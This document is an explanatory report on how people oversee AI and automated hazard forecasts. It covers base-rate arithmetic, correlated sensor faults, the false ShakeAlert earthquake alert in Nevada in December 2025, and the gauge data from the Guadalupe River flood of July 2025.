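# Human oversight of AI hazard forecasts: telling a real pattern from a sensor error or a coincidence

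## How a forecast can mistake a fault or a coincidence for a hazard

Hazard forecasting means estimating where and when an earthquake, flood, storm or similar danger will strike, or detecting one early enough for people to act. Agencies have long done this with physical equations, statistics and human judgement. They now also use machine learning, in which software learns rules from past records. The results go to emergency managers, who decide on alerts, evacuations, staffing and closures and usually have no specialist training in the hazard. Often a forecaster, such as a meteorologist, hydrologist or seismologist, first judges the model's output and issues or explains the forecast.

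Human oversight of an AI hazard forecast means monitoring it and being able to correct, withhold or withdraw it. A model trained on flood records computes a higher chance of a flood when today's data resemble the data that preceded past floods, even if the resemblance comes from a broken sensor or a coincidence. Someone has to find out whether the cause is a real hazard, a fault or a coincidence, sometimes within minutes and in the middle of the night.

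### From the instrument to the emergency manager

For example, a flood forecast for a small, fast-rising river might start with a gauge on a bridge that measures the water level every few minutes. A radio or satellite link carries the readings to an agency, where automatic quality-control tests pass, flag or reject each one. A model combines the readings that pass with rainfall data to compute the chance of flooding over the next six hours. Forecasters call this output "guidance" because it is one input to the forecast and does not go directly to the public. A hydrologist compares it with radar and neighbouring gauges. The emergency manager then receives a forecast and decides whether to close the low-lying road.

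Suppose the computed chance of a flood jumps from 2% to 60%. The jump may be a signal, a pattern in the data that the hazard itself caused, as when the river is rising. It may be an artefact, a pattern that comes from the instrument, the data link, the processing or the way people collected the records. For example, a floating branch may have lodged under the sensor. Or the jump may be a coincidence, a match between a pattern and an event that is due to chance alone. In that case, a harmless combination of readings happened to precede two or three floods in the records, and the model learned it as a rule.

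Working equipment can still produce artefacts. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a test of small image-recognition models, the highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a wall lamp in a bedroom. The cameras worked properly, but the processing could not distinguish fog from smoke. The simulated satellite mission in *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) had a similar problem. After the software merged two spectral bands into one image, small groups of islands by day and glinting dry land by night were repeatedly mistaken for fire.

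Coincidences are harder to catch than faults, because every part of the system may be working correctly. Someone who looks only at data from before earthquakes will miss the times when the same pattern appeared and no earthquake soon followed. A researcher named Heki found that the electron content of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, rose by about 8% about 40 minutes before a giant earthquake in Japan. He then found the same rise before giant earthquakes in Chile and Sumatra. StatsChat's *Quake prediction* (2015), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, points out that a later search for a similar disturbance, measured somewhat differently, found 24 cases, only one of them shortly before an earthquake.

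Each link of the chain can fail in the live data, and a corresponding failure can occur in the archive of past readings and labels from which the model learned. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "flood" or "no flood".

| Link | Fault in today's data | Fault in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Debris jams the gauge, and the reading sticks or jumps | A badly placed sensor read too high for years |
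| Data link | Readings arrive late, twice or under another station's name | The link failed during the worst floods and left gaps there |
| Quality control | The tests reject a true record rise, or pass a false one | Earlier tests deleted the extremes, so training included none |
| Model | Conditions lie outside anything in the training data | Wrong labels, or chance patterns that the model learned as rules |
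| Forecaster | Counts two products as two opinions although both use one gauge | Past warnings drew observers to some places and not to others |
| Emergency manager | Reads a 30% chance as "no flood" | Officials logged only the floods that led to a call-out |

Live faults and archive faults call for different checks. For a live fault, the forecaster can open the raw readings, look at the next gauge upstream, or telephone someone who can see the river. These checks miss an archive fault, because today's instruments are working. The developer's own testing tends to miss it too, since the test data usually come from the same archive. The photographs used in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* include a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers labelled "smoke", and some of the apparent false alarms near the horizon may be distant smoke that nobody labelled.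 A model that correctly ignores the plume gets a lower score. Data leakage, in which information from the test data or from the future reaches the model during training, can also make a model look better in testing than it is.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a chain with no fault in it produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Take a hazard that occurs on 1 day in 1,000. That figure is the base rate: how often the hazard occurs at that place and in that period, before anyone has seen a forecast. Take a detector that catches 90% of events and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. Over 10,000 days, a little more than 27 years, the counts come out like this:

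- The hazard occurs on 10 days, and the detector catches 9 of them.
- The other 9,990 days are quiet, and the detector gives a false alarm on about 100 of them.

Of roughly 109 alarms, 9 are real. An alarm from this rather good detector therefore means about an 8% chance of a real event.

The same arithmetic is well known in medicine. In *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, Matthews (2025) describes a breast-cancer screening test that finds 85% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 0.5% of the women screened have the disease, a woman who tests positive has about a 4% chance of having cancer. People who guess 85% commit the base-rate fallacy. Matthews also shows that even a precursor that appeared before every major earthquake would produce mostly false alarms unless its false alarm rate were below the base rate of major earthquakes. For a given city in a given week,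 that base rate is far under 1%.

In the river example, too, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% increases the chance that an alarm is correct only from 8% to 9%. Keeping the hit rate at 90% but cutting false alarms from 1% of quiet days to 0.1% increases that chance to 47%.

A second detector helps far more than a better first one. The rule, due to Bayes, is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

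The odds before the alarm are 1 to 999. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. After one alarm the odds are 90 to 999, which is the 8% probability already found. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also gives an alarm, the odds are multiplied by 90 again, to 8,100 to 999, or about 89%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two detectors are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. On a quiet day when the first gives a false alarm, the second must still have just a 1% chance of giving one too, and the same must hold for the events they miss. If both read the same gauge in the same way, the second alarm adds nothing and the chance that the hazard is real stays at 8%. If only one in ten of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also trips the second, the chance falls from 89% to about 43%. Engineers call an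 error that many instruments share at once common-mode noise, and fifty sensors that agree because of it are little better evidence than one. Reviewers therefore need to check what two agreeing sources have in common.

Checking again with the same instrument provides some independent evidence, but not much. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), requiring a detection to persist over time cut the share of harmless video clips that set off a fire or smoke alarm from 52% to 4%, while the system still caught 23 of 24 clips with real fire or smoke. There were only 25 harmless clips, so 4% is a single clip and the true rate could be much higher. The rule filters out flicker and passing glare, but it is much less effective against a bank of fog, which also persists. In the night-time case from the satellite simulation, later passes removed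 every false fire except the brightest.

Test results can hide how often a model's alarms would be false in use. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six current general-purpose AI models on frames from wildfire cameras, 112 with smoke and 112 without. Given an earlier reference frame for comparison, the models found between 55% and 74% of the smoke frames, with false-positive rates from zero to 6%. Suppose a model finds 70% of smoke frames and wrongly flags 5% of frames without smoke, both within those ranges. On a test set where half the frames show smoke, 93% of its alarms would be right, but on a hillside where one frame in a thousand shows smoke, fewer than 2% would be.

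### The basic measures

The hit rate is the share of events that a forecast or alarm predicted. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecasts or alarms that no event followed. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body that maintains a guide to scoring forecasts, illustrates both with an invented year of rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 days and had been forecast for 82 of them, a hit rate of 78%. Rain was forecast for 120 days but did not fall on 38 of them, a false alarm ratio of 32%.

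The false alarm *rate* differs from the false alarm ratio. It divides the same 38 false alarms by the 260 dry days, which gives 15%. For rare hazards, the rate is much lower than the ratio. The river detector, for example, has a false alarm rate of 1% and a false alarm ratio of 92%. Because the names are so similar, a buyer who is quoted the rate can mistake it for the ratio.

Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm ratio is enough alone, because anyone can raise the hit rate by issuing more alarms. The World Meteorological Organization's manual *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) includes the principle that no single measure describes the quality of a forecast. An average over different kinds of cases can also mislead. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, two models met a target of detecting 95%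 of positive images overall, but they found only 91.8% and 91.4% of the images that showed smoke without flames. Higher detection rates on images with visible fire brought the overall rate up to the target. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so these misses matter most in an early-warning system.

Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, is nearly useless for rare events. The river detector is right on 99.0% of days, but a rule that never gives an alarm is right on 99.9%. Such a rule can serve as a baseline, a simple model that a complex one must beat to justify its complexity. Meteorologists usually use the long-term average as a baseline, or assume that nothing will change from the latest observation. The American forecaster J. P. Finley claimed in 1884 that over 97% of his tornado predictions had succeeded. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked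 example from an Australian weather research centre, puts their improvement over random chance, a weak baseline, at 36%.

Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 4% chance happen about 4 times in 100. One forecast isn't enough to check this. The usual method is to sort many forecasts into bins (all those near 10%, all those near 20%) and count how often the event followed in each, which can take decades for a rare hazard. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve, because someone who announces the long-term average every day will be well calibrated without ever telling an emergency manager anything new.

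A prospective test uses events that had not happened when the forecasts were fixed. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, written for a 1995 colloquium, Jackson asks for probabilities stated in advance for given intervals of time, place and magnitude, with no adjustment of parameters. The WMO manual requires equally precise wording. A forecast of more than 50 mm of rain in the southern half of Madagascar tomorrow can be verified only if everyone knows where the southern half begins and which hours count as tomorrow. Prospective tests are slow, but they are the best protection against coincidence and leakage because nobody can fit a pattern to an event that has not happened yet.

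### Where a person can stand

A person can confirm each alarm before it goes out, as happens with AI wildfire cameras. In March 2026, software spotted what looked like smoke over Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and largest utility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). Crews held the fire under 7 acres. The chief executive of the camera company Pano AI told KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that a person reviews every alert, and she recalled an early "smoke" detection that was a snow blower. The delay from review matters little where cameras detect fires long before the public reports them. The Arizona utility says its cameras beat the first emergency call by about 45 minutes on average.

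California's dispatch centres also verify camera alerts before sending engines. GovTech reported that in one year the cameras detected 1,668 of 7,553 fires, 636 of them before any emergency call. Judging the human check would also require knowing how many alarms reviewers rejected and how many of those were fires.

In other settings, forecasters weigh the model's output alongside radar, other models and their own experience, rather than approving or rejecting a single alarm. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern reports on interviews with 29 US National Weather Service forecasters between 2021 and 2023. Their trust in AI guidance grew in overlapping phases as they got to know a product, tested it outside live operations, and then watched it in real time. They worried that models trained on few extreme cases would miss rare events, and that colleagues would rely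 on a product outside the conditions it was built for. The interviews predate much of the AI guidance now in use, but the worry about rare events follows directly from how such models learn.

Some hazards leave no time for human review before an alert. An earthquake warning system detects shaking that has already begun and alerts places the shaking has not yet reached. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes a hypothetical case in which an early alert gives up to 48 seconds of notice but risks being a false alarm, while waiting until the earthquake's size is clearer leaves 8 seconds. Nobody can review a seismogram in that time, so the system sends the alert automatically and people examine it afterwards, as with the false earthquake alert in Nevada in December 2025.

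The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response each alarm triggers. Lumley thought that evacuating central Wellington on a false alarm once every two years would be too often. In the discussion under his StatsChat article, he conceded that the same alarm might still justify closing tunnels or holding flights.

Putting a person at one of these points is not enough to make oversight work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervention and give conditions for each. To monitor, the overseer must have the relevant cues, be able to detect them, and interpret them correctly. In the river example, a hydrologist who sees only "60%" on a screen lacks the raw gauge trace. If the trace is in the ninth of twelve windows, the hydrologist may not notice it. A hydrologist who does notice a vertical jump in the trace may still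 mistake it for a flash flood. To intervene, the person must have the authority and skill to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. A night-shift forecaster who needs a supervisor's signature to withhold an automatic warning may meet neither condition. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent.

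They also separate real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. This split matches the two columns of the table above fairly well. The person on duty may catch the jammed gauge, but people will usually discover a sensor that read too high for years, or a label that was wrong from the start, only by comparing a long run of forecasts with what happened.

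Even with good cues, people are bad at long stretches of passive watching. The river detector gives about four alarms a year, and only about one every three years is real. On average, the person on duty will have correctly dismissed eleven alarms before the one that should wake the town.

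## The false earthquake alert in Nevada, December 2025

Just after 8 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and northern California sounded an alarm and showed an instruction to drop, cover and hold on. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the earthquake early-warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. Its software had calculated that a magnitude 5.9 earthquake had struck near Dayton, Nevada, about 14 miles east of Carson City, but there was no earthquake. The alert reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre, according to *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025).

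ShakeAlert's detection software does not use machine learning, but the case still matters for AI forecasts because a learned model connected to the same stations would have received the same false readings.

### From detection to cancellation

USGS's automatic log, *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), lists the first message at 8:07:09, although the agency's public statement gives the time as 8:06. The log also lists the predicted shaking, which was moderate in Carson City about 7 seconds after the message, light in Reno after about 12 seconds, and light in South Lake Tahoe after about 15. The alert reached phones through the federal Wireless Emergency Alerts system and MyShake, a free app. According to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, at least one television station reported the earthquake as real.

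Nobody reviewed the alert before it went out. ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automated but staff are on watch around the clock. They checked the data after the alert, concluded that it was false and removed the earthquake from the USGS web pages. Fang puts the cancellation several minutes after the alert.

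At 8:45, USGS posted on X that there had been no earthquake (SFist, 2025). Lyon County, which includes Dayton, asked residents not to call 911 (2 News Nevada, 2025). The Berkeley laboratory that developed MyShake posted a statement at 9:55.

The entry was deleted within minutes, but the explicit correction took 38 minutes. In between, anyone who looked up the earthquake, including one woman whom the app had woken, found nothing listed. An emergency manager could not safely conclude from the missing entry that the alert was false, because the website might have been slow.

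### How the software detects an earthquake

An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak P wave, followed by slower waves that do most of the damage. Early warning works because a data link is much faster than either. USGS's *ShakeAlert System Algorithms* describes the steps:

1. A program called EPIC looks for the start of a P wave at each station. A sudden movement that meets its criteria is a trigger.
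2. EPIC declares an earthquake only if at least four stations have triggered and they make up at least 40% of the stations nearby.
3. It estimates the epicentre and starting time from the arrival times, and the magnitude from how far the ground moved. It uses between half a second and about four seconds of data from each station.
4. A second program, FinDer, compares the pattern of peak acceleration with precomputed templates of earthquakes of different sizes. It also needs at least four stations, and they must be neighbours.
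5. Other software combines the estimates in a weighted average, predicts the shaking at each place and issues a message if the result passes set thresholds.

A third detection program, GFAST, uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has shifted, but it contributes only at magnitude 7.0 and above. The description mentions no learned component, but the AI Incident Database still lists the false alert as *Incident 1303*.

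Another safeguard, the Alert Pause, limits alerts to within 100 km of the epicentre for the first five seconds, because early magnitude estimates rest on little data and tend to be too high. *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from May 2023 near Prattville, California. The first estimate was magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later it had fallen to 5.5, and the pause had kept an unnecessary emergency alert from reaching Sacramento.

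### What went wrong

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) gives preliminary findings. The false earthquake came from five stations near the California–Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data-processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise, which is common there but rarely strong enough to cause concern. USGS concluded that its safeguards against such signals had been "insufficient".

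In this report's terms, all five readings were artefacts, and they arrived together partly by coincidence. The communications fault may have begun at one station. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, pointed to a faulty power system at one station. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory, said that this station had caused the data-transmission problems and that the software should have discarded the bad data. The January findings do not mention the power system, so that part of the explanation is less certain.

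The explanation also changed as people examined the data. On the day of the alert, a USGS official told KQED that at least four stations had detected ground motion and that his team might investigate in the field. According to the January account, only the urban station had clearly responded to a real vibration, and the others had sent data that looked like shaking.

The published rules suggest how the false readings could have passed:

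- **The 40% rule.** Five triggered stations are enough if no more than 12 stations count as nearby. The January findings do not give the actual number.
- **The location estimate.** An epicentre and a starting time make three unknowns: latitude, longitude and time. Four arrival times leave only one spare measurement to show that the readings do not fit together, and five leave two. Unrelated triggers can therefore look like a wave spreading from a single point.
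- **The Alert Pause.** The Bay Area is almost three times as far away as the 100 km limit, so phones there must have received the alert after the pause ended. By then a real but overestimated earthquake would often have shrunk. In the log, the first, highest and final estimates are all 5.9.

### Five stations but only three causes

A requirement for several stations to agree is a strong safeguard if their faults are unrelated. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false trigger in a given ten-second window. The chance that five particular stations all do so independently is

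(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

Now suppose that a link fault, also with a chance of 1 in 1,000, trips three of the stations at once. The false alert then needs only three separate faults: the link, the broken seismometer and the urban noise. The chance is

(1/1,000)³ = 10⁻⁹

That is a million times more likely. With ten-second windows, that one group of stations would produce a false alert about once in 320 years instead of about once in 320 million years. ShakeAlert uses about 1,400 seismic stations, enough for 280 separate groups of five. If every group had the same weakness, a false alert would occur somewhere about once a year. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows how a shared link can turn a practically impossible event into one that engineers should expect.

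The shared link also weakens the four-station rule. Once it has tripped three stations, one more false trigger is enough.

One remedy is to count independent data paths instead of stations. If the software had counted the three stations behind the faulty link as one, it would have had three sources in December, fewer than the required four. But the same rule would delay the alert for a real earthquake in Nevada if most of the nearby stations used that link. Designers would also have to keep an up-to-date list of which stations share power, communications and processing. USGS has not said whether it is considering such a rule.

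Satellite positioning already provides data through a largely separate path. When two large earthquakes struck Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, the seismic data arrived late but the satellite data showed no unusual delay, according to McGuire and colleagues. But positioning data are too noisy to confirm or rule out most smaller earthquakes, so GFAST could not help show that the reported magnitude 5.9 earthquake was false. Its measurements also have shared errors, which are discussed in "The GPS signal reported before large earthquakes".

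### The cost of waiting for more evidence

A simpler remedy would be to require more stations or a few more seconds of data. Judging by the December log, either change could reduce the warning time in a real earthquake at the same spot. McGuire and colleagues cite an estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on.

| Place | Warning as computed | Warning after a 5-second check |
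|---|---|---|
| Carson City | about 7 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| Reno | about 12 seconds | about 7 seconds |
| South Lake Tahoe | about 15 seconds | about 10 seconds |

Delivering the alert to phones takes another 0.5 to 5 seconds for many users. After a five-second check, Carson City, which had the strongest predicted shaking of the three locations, would get no usable warning. Based on the log's figures, the shaking spreads at about 3.6 km per second, so each extra second of checking adds about 3.6 km to the radius within which the alert arrives too late.

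Requiring more stations to detect an earthquake before issuing an alert causes a longer delay where stations are sparse. In densely instrumented areas, the first alert usually comes 4 to 6 seconds after an earthquake begins. For the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, EPIC took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, which was only magnitude 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. Requiring more stations would have made that delay longer.

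McGuire and colleagues found that raising the alert threshold to about magnitude 5.5 would not harm performance in large earthquakes. This would spare people many alerts for minor shaking, but it would not have stopped the false magnitude 5.9 alert.

ShakeAlert's record is another reason to avoid a drastic change. The MyShake team counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Lux said that the December alert was the first for an earthquake that had not happened. That is a false alarm ratio of about 0.6%, compared with 92% for the invented river detector in "How a forecast can mistake a fault or a coincidence for a hazard". Some of the alerts counted as real overestimated the earthquake. In 2021 the system announced a magnitude 6 earthquake near Truckee, California, that was actually a 4.7 (Lin, 2025, *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada*).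 In June 2026 an overestimate for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California sent alerts to Reno, more than 180 miles away.

After the June alert, Rowe said she would rather receive a warning and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). That is reasonable for a person who only has to get under a table. An operator whose trains slow automatically may want a higher alert threshold, and ShakeAlert lets licensed partners choose one within limits that USGS sets. Repeated unnecessary alerts could also lead people to ignore later ones, though McGuire and colleagues caution that this effect is not yet well understood for earthquake warnings.

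### Where people can still intervene

Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) reports that in one earthquake MyShake reached a fifth of the closest devices within half a second of receiving the message. That is too fast for a person to check the alert first, so human oversight has to happen before the alert, through design and testing, or afterwards, through cancellation and review.

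Before a software change goes live, USGS replays recorded earthquakes through it and then runs it on live data for at least two weeks (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026, *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*). The live test can catch common faults but is unlikely to catch one that depends on a rare combination of conditions. ShakeAlert had sent public alerts for about six years before December 2025, and a fault that occurs once in six years has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

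Engineers therefore have to add rare faults to the tests on purpose. The tests for an earlier version already included instrument calibrations and noisy data, according to *ShakeAlert v. 2.0 Testing and Certification*. The readings from 4 December would be an obvious addition, as would variants in which the link fault affects four or five stations instead of three.

Cancellation could be faster and clearer. The person on watch needs to see the raw readings, the stations that triggered and the links those stations share, and needs the authority to withdraw the alert before anyone has explained the fault. The correction should also reach the same phones as the alarm. The accounts of 4 December mention deleted web pages and a post on X, but no follow-up emergency message to phones.

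USGS temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert for the review, Graff reported. This prevented a repeat but left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake. In January the agency said it was working to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have published a final report or a list of completed changes.

There were more false detections on 23 March 2026, when USGS's automatic system reported several earthquakes in California that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). They set off no loud phone alarms, and all were below magnitude 4.5, the threshold for MyShake alerts. It is unclear whether they were related to the December error.

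Outside scrutiny came within a week of the false alert. In a letter dated 10 December, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, asked USGS:

- why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, and why on that day;
- which safeguards check unusual readings before a public alert, and whether the agency was considering more;
- how it was working with state and local emergency officials to assess the effects and reduce disruption in future;
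- which criteria decide whether an alert goes out.

The January findings largely resolve the question about the stations. They include little about the safeguards except that these exist and failed, and nothing about work with emergency officials. USGS and its partners had already published the alert criteria. Federal emergency alerts go out for earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 and above, to areas where the software predicts at least light shaking. MyShake alerts start at magnitude 4.5 and cover a wider area.

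California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs. The Department of the Interior, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical. The January findings don't settle this dispute, because they don't cover staffing or budgets and a technical fault can still result from poor maintenance.

### Learned filters for false triggers

Machine learning could help when EPIC accepts or rejects a trigger. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test version of EPIC with a learned classifier that separates earthquakes from other signals. The test version began running on live data in April 2023. If it was still running in December 2025, how it classified the five false triggers would directly test whether this approach helps.

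A better filter could also make the system faster. *An EPIC Machine Learning Implementation* suggests that more reliable triggers might allow detection with fewer than four stations. But if the minimum had been three in December, the broken link could have supplied enough triggers by itself, unless the filter had recognised them as false.

Ege Adıgüzel and colleagues presented another approach, RECOVAR, at the European Geosciences Union's 2026 meeting. Their abstract appears in Copernicus' *Machine Learning and Statistical Models Applied to Earthquake Occurrence*. Most learned detectors train on recordings that people have labelled as earthquakes or noise, but RECOVAR trains on continuous, unlabelled recordings. It separately trains several neural networks to compress a recording into a short numerical summary and reconstruct it. The summaries resemble one another when an earthquake wave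 arrives but not for random noise, so RECOVAR uses their similarity as the detection score.

The researchers used RECOVAR to filter the output of PhaseNet, a widely used machine-learning detector that marks when earthquake waves arrive. On a cautious setting, RECOVAR kept 99% of PhaseNet's correct detections and removed half of the false ones. On a stricter setting, it removed 83% of the false detections but kept only 84% of the correct ones.

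A rough calculation estimates how these settings might affect a system that needs triggers from four stations to issue an alert. It assumes that the same percentages apply to EPIC's triggers, which nobody has shown, and that the filter classifies each true trigger independently. The last two columns give the chance that at least four of five false triggers pass the filter.

| Setting | First four true triggers all survive | False alert if the filter's mistakes are unrelated | False alert if three triggers survive or fail together |
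|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 96% | 19% | 38% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.4% | 5% |

On the strict setting, alerts for half of all real earthquakes would have to wait for at least a fifth station. Three triggers from one broken link may look alike, in which case a filter that accepts one will probably accept all three. On the strict setting, this makes a false alert about 15 times more likely. An early-warning filter would also have at most a few seconds of data, and the abstract gives no results for such short recordings.

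RECOVAR's test scores also depend on the quality of the labels. Its researchers report scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on two standard archives, STEAD and INSTANCE. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen earthquake recording ranks above a randomly chosen noise recording. *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) found earthquakes in about 1.9% of INSTANCE's "noise" recordings. Correctly identifying these earthquakes lowers RECOVAR's score, as with the cooling-tower plume labelled "smoke".

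To find the errors, the researchers ran a group of detectors over the noise recordings and inspected those in which the detectors agreed on an earthquake. In STEAD, the detectors agreed on 208 of 235,426 recordings, but 14 of the 208 were instrument glitches. In TXED, another archive, they flagged 458 recordings, of which only 16 contained a clear earthquake. A person had to look at the waveforms to reject the others.

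## River gauges and the Guadalupe River flood of July 2025

The false earthquake alert in Nevada went out because software accepted bad readings, but quality control can also fail by rejecting good readings that look impossible. On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River at Hunt, a small community in the Texas Hill Country, rose almost 30 feet (9 m) in under four hours. The rise was real, though a broken sensor can produce similar readings. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flood killed 137 people in several counties, 27 of them at Camp Mystic, a riverside summer camp.

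### The readings at Hunt

USGS runs the gauge at Hunt, about 5 miles downstream of the camp. The broadcaster Fox 4 lists these readings, in local time:

| Time | Level (feet) | Average rise since the row above (feet per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m., 3 July | 7.63 | |
| 1:15 a.m., 4 July | 7.69 | 0.02 |
| 3:00 a.m. | 10 | 1.3 |
| 4:05 a.m. | 22 | 11 |
| 5:10 a.m. | 37.52 | 14 |

The gauge failed at 5:10, when the river was still rising in nearly a straight line, so the true crest was higher than the last reading. A National Weather Service (NWS) meteorologist first told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the gauge had failed at 29½ feet, 8 feet below the later figure. Readings that arrived late could explain the difference.

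The NWS *July 2025 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2025) lists the crest at Hunt as 37.52 feet and notes that the gauge was destroyed. A year later, The Texas Tribune (2026) still cited 37.5 feet as the record. The archived peak for the largest flood at Hunt is therefore the height at which the gauge broke, and a model trained on those levels would learn a peak that is too low.

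### From water level to flow

A river gauge measures the height of the water surface, usually with a float, a pressure sensor or a radar unit. The float rides up and down in a well connected to the river. The pressure sensor measures the weight of the water above a point near the bed. The radar unit, mounted under a bridge, times an echo from the surface to find the distance to the water, then subtracts that distance from its own height.

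River gauges measure the water level from a local reference point. At Center Point, downstream of Hunt, users must add 1,529.54 feet to a reading to get the elevation, according to USGS's *Continuous data graphs Guadalupe Rv nr Center Point, TX*.

Flood models usually need flow, the volume of water that passes each second. Hydrologists measure the river's width, depth and speed at various levels, then fit a rating curve that converts level into flow. A common form is

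flow = a × (level − level at zero flow)ᵇ

The curve is least reliable in extreme floods, when measuring is dangerous and few earlier measurements exist. According to Bose and colleagues, the river at Hunt carried 108,000 cubic feet per second at 28.38 feet in 1987 and 206,000 at 36.60 feet in 1932. A curve through those two points, with zero flow at a level of zero, has an exponent b of about 2.5 and gives roughly 220,000 cubic feet per second at 37.52 feet. USGS estimated the 2025 peak at 314,000 from the marks the water left on the banks. The gap could come from a crest well above the last reading, a channel that has changed since 1932, or a curve that is wrong at that height.

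The flow figures in the gauge data were much lower. *Guadalupe River Hydrologic Assessment for the July 4, 2025 Flood Event* (Pantell, 2025), a county engineering report, lists a recorded peak of 120,000 cubic feet per second at Hunt. The river had carried nearly that much in 1987 at a level 9 feet lower, so the flow record probably stopped before the level record did. A gauge above Bear Creek, near Kerrville, recorded 34.40 feet of water but a flow of only 86.3 cubic feet per second, not far above an ordinary summer flow. That gauge produces flow figures only for low water, so a model trained on them would learn that one of the largest floods on the river had a very low flow.

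Several other faults can corrupt either the level or its conversion to flow:

- Debris can block a radar beam or jam a float. It can also pile up against a bridge and raise the water there but not elsewhere.
- Ice can dam a river, so that the level is high while little water flows. The reading is correct, but the usual rating curve turns it into far too much flow.
- Silt can clog the inlet of a float well, which makes the reading lag or stick. Silt on the river bed changes the rating curve.
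- If a flood or a vehicle shifts the gauge's reference point, every later reading is wrong by the same amount.
- A lost data link leaves a gap. Some systems fill it by repeating the last value, which can look like a steady river.

### What "provisional" means

USGS publishes gauge readings within minutes and marks them provisional, meaning any value may change until the record is approved. Before approving it, USGS hydrographers compare the readings with field measurements and high-water marks and correct errors, a process that can take months.

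Published figures for the river level at Kerrville at 6:45 a.m. differ by about 3 feet. USA Today downloaded a USGS reading of 34.29 feet, marked "P" for provisional. Morris gives 37.48 feet for the same minute and does not explain the difference. USGS's *Project Alert Notice (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025), issued later that morning, reports that a crew had repaired the Kerrville gauge and was trying to measure the flow. The gauge at Hunt was not reporting, and USGS could not reach the site at that time.

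Developers often train and test flood models on the corrected archive, but a model in operation has to use provisional data, so its test score may be too high. A fairer test replays past floods with the readings as they arrived, including the delays, gaps and errors that people later fixed.

### Four simple tests

Automatic quality control usually starts with a few simple tests that catch common faults. Each test could also have flagged correct readings on the Guadalupe.

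A plausible-range test rejects a level below the river bed or an absurd value from a garbled transmission. The upper limit is harder to set. If the limit at Hunt had been the 1932 record of 36.60 feet, the test would have rejected the 5:10 reading, the highest the gauge ever sent. Raising the limit to the latest crest may not help for long. At Comfort, farther downstream, the river reached 35.64 feet in 2025 and as much as 37 feet on 16 July 2026. A limit based on the site, such as the height of the sensor, is safer than one based on past floods.

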